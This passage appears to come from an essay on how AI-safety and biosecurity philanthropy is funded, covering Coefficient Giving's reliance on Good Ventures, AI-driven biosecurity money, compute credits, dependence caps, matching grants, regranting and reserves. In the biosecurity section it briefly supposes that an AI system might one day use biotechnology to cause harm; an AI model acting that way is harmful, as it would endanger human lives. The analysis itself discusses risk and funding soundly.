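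Manifund's list exaggerates the agreement, though, because it includes only funders of AI safety. A fairer test would compare how donors who considered both AI and biosecurity divided their money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's panels come closer to that, although Tallinn influences who sits on them.

Correlated judgements can still be right. If thirteen funders all changed their minds after seeing the same measurements of AI progress, their number adds little, but the measurements may be excellent evidence. Berger credited people who expected rapid progress with a better forecasting record, which is a stronger reason to trust them than the number of foundations that now agree. However, that record supports their forecasts about AI's abilities, and is weaker evidence on whether another dollar would do more good in AI safety than in biosecurity.

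### Biosecurity money that comes through AI

Concern about AI now brings money into biosecurity. The OpenAI Foundation counts resilience to biological threats as part of its AI resilience programme, and in July 2026 it announced that Dan Wattendorf would lead that work. In its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient cited progress in AI as a reason to spend more and faster.

AI could help people with little training make biological weapons, and an AI system might eventually use biotechnology to cause harm itself. In a survey that Coefficient cited in 2025, specialists and skilled forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if AI models matched top virologists on certain laboratory troubleshooting tests. Within months, leading models had some of those abilities. For a donor who accepts this estimate, biosecurity is partly a defence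 against AI.

The link between AI safety and biosecurity may protect biosecurity's funding. A donor who cares mainly about AI has a reason to support better masks or faster vaccines, so biosecurity can grow along with AI safety instead of competing with it. If Coefficient's leaders had seen the two as unrelated, they might have spent the extra $70 million or so on more AI grants.

But the link also means that both causes could lose money at once. If AI progress stalled, donors might cut biological work they had justified by pointing to AI. In the worst case, Coefficient's biosecurity budget would fall from more than $100 million back to about $30 million. That is probably too pessimistic, because the call gave other reasons for urgency. One was that scientists might cause a catastrophe by creating mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules.

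Some projects depend on AI much more than others. Cleaner indoor air and protective equipment, two of the areas in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity*, would help against any airborne pandemic, including a natural one. Safeguards on AI models that can assist with biology would lose much of their purpose if models stopped improving. The Hewlett grant would also be less useful, since it funds research on how to interpret AI models' test scores. Groups that work on air and equipment could go back to donors with no interest in AI if their present donors left.

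AI companies often support biosecurity with credits and access to their models instead of cash. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would contribute up to £200 million in this form, on top of £100 million from the British government. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a similar offer, which gives vetted developers and US government partners access to a specialised biology model. Credits may speed up research considerably, but they cannot pay a technician's salary or buy respirators, so counting them at face value would make biosecurity look much better funded than it is.

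AI money also influences what biosecurity groups propose. A detection project may add an AI component to improve its chances of funding from a resilience programme. This could be useful, since AI can speed up sequencing and vaccine design. But biosecurity could end up with plenty of money for testing AI models and too little for ventilation, which no AI company backs.

### Remedies and what they cost

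Coefficient is trying to bring in more donors. It more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, and its partnerships team grew from two people to ten. In October 2026 it put Joe Huston in charge of advising major philanthropists. If Good Ventures' wealth collapsed, these other donors could keep funding some grants.

They would do less to protect the field against a mistake in judgement. A donor who follows Coefficient's recommendations brings new money but the same opinion, so in the formula *n* rises while *r* stays close to 1. More independent advisers would help, but they would have to duplicate some of Coefficient's research. Working with many donors can also make an organisation more cautious, and Berger warned that Coefficient might become less willing to fund unusual projects.

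Many of Coefficient's leading AI grantees want less than half of their money to come from a single funder such as Good Ventures. If a group caps that share at half, each dollar from another donor lets it accept one more dollar from Good Ventures. If a donor who gives $400,000 leaves, a group at the cap must also give up $400,000 from Good Ventures, losing $800,000 in all.

Such a limit would hurt biosecurity much more than AI if it applied to each field as a whole. In 2025 other known funders gave AI $157 million and biosecurity $2.6 million, so Coefficient could have given each field no more than those amounts. Total funding would have fallen by 45% for AI, to about $314 million, and by 84% for biosecurity, to about $5 million. The ratio of AI to biosecurity funding would have risen from 17 to 1 to about 60 to 1. A limit on dependence makes sense only where a field already has other donors,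 or where Coefficient is willing to wait while grantees find them.

Matching grants can attract those donors, and Coefficient has occasionally offered a dollar for every dollar that an AI grantee raises elsewhere. Tallinn offered Lightcone Commons $10 million on condition that other funders put in as much. But matching gives more money to causes that already have many supporters, so using it equally in both fields would probably increase the tilt towards AI. A larger match for biosecurity, perhaps three dollars for one, would counteract this. The field would still be almost as dependent on its main donor, though, because that donor would provide 75% of the combined money.

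Regranting spreads funding decisions among more people, so a good idea is less likely to go unfunded because one person overlooks it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, has about 40 speculators who can fund projects without waiting for a full round. Each has a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, and their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. Regranting does not necessarily help biosecurity, however, since regrantors may favour AI as strongly as the Future Fund's did.

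Wider participation has its own drawbacks. Lightcone Commons normally charges 5% on top of grants, which would be about $2.25 million on the $45 million it expects to distribute in its first round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 process caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, according to Ethan Ashkie, who runs the organisation that administers it. Some applications that evaluators wanted to fund did not go through. Berger doubts that moving grantmakers from a funder's payroll to a grantee's saves much money.

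A donor could make regranting help biosecurity by setting aside a fixed budget for the field and choosing regrantors who know it. Biosecurity projects would then compete only with one another for that money. The donor would have to accept that some of it might do less good than the best unfunded AI grant, which conflicts with Coefficient's aim of equal marginal returns. But if the donor is unsure of its estimates of those returns, it may be reasonable to accept the loss to keep biosecurity's specialists and organisations in place.

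Reserves protect grantees more directly. A group with a $2 million budget that gets three-quarters of it from one donor needs $1.5 million in reserve to cover a year without that donor. For biosecurity as a whole, covering the loss of $100 million a year for six months would take $50 million, which is probably more than Coefficient gave the field in 2025. If a group has a 5% chance each year of losing its main donor, it will need its reserve once in 20 years on average. Donors who expect dangerous AI or engineered pandemics much sooner than that may reasonably prefer to spend the money now.

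Multi-year grants paid in instalments cost less than full reserves, but they are safe only while the donor can pay. FTX's grantees learned that promised instalments may never arrive, and that even money already received may not be secure if the donor fails. The safest reserve therefore comes from a different donor, which AI safety groups can find much more easily than biosecurity groups can.
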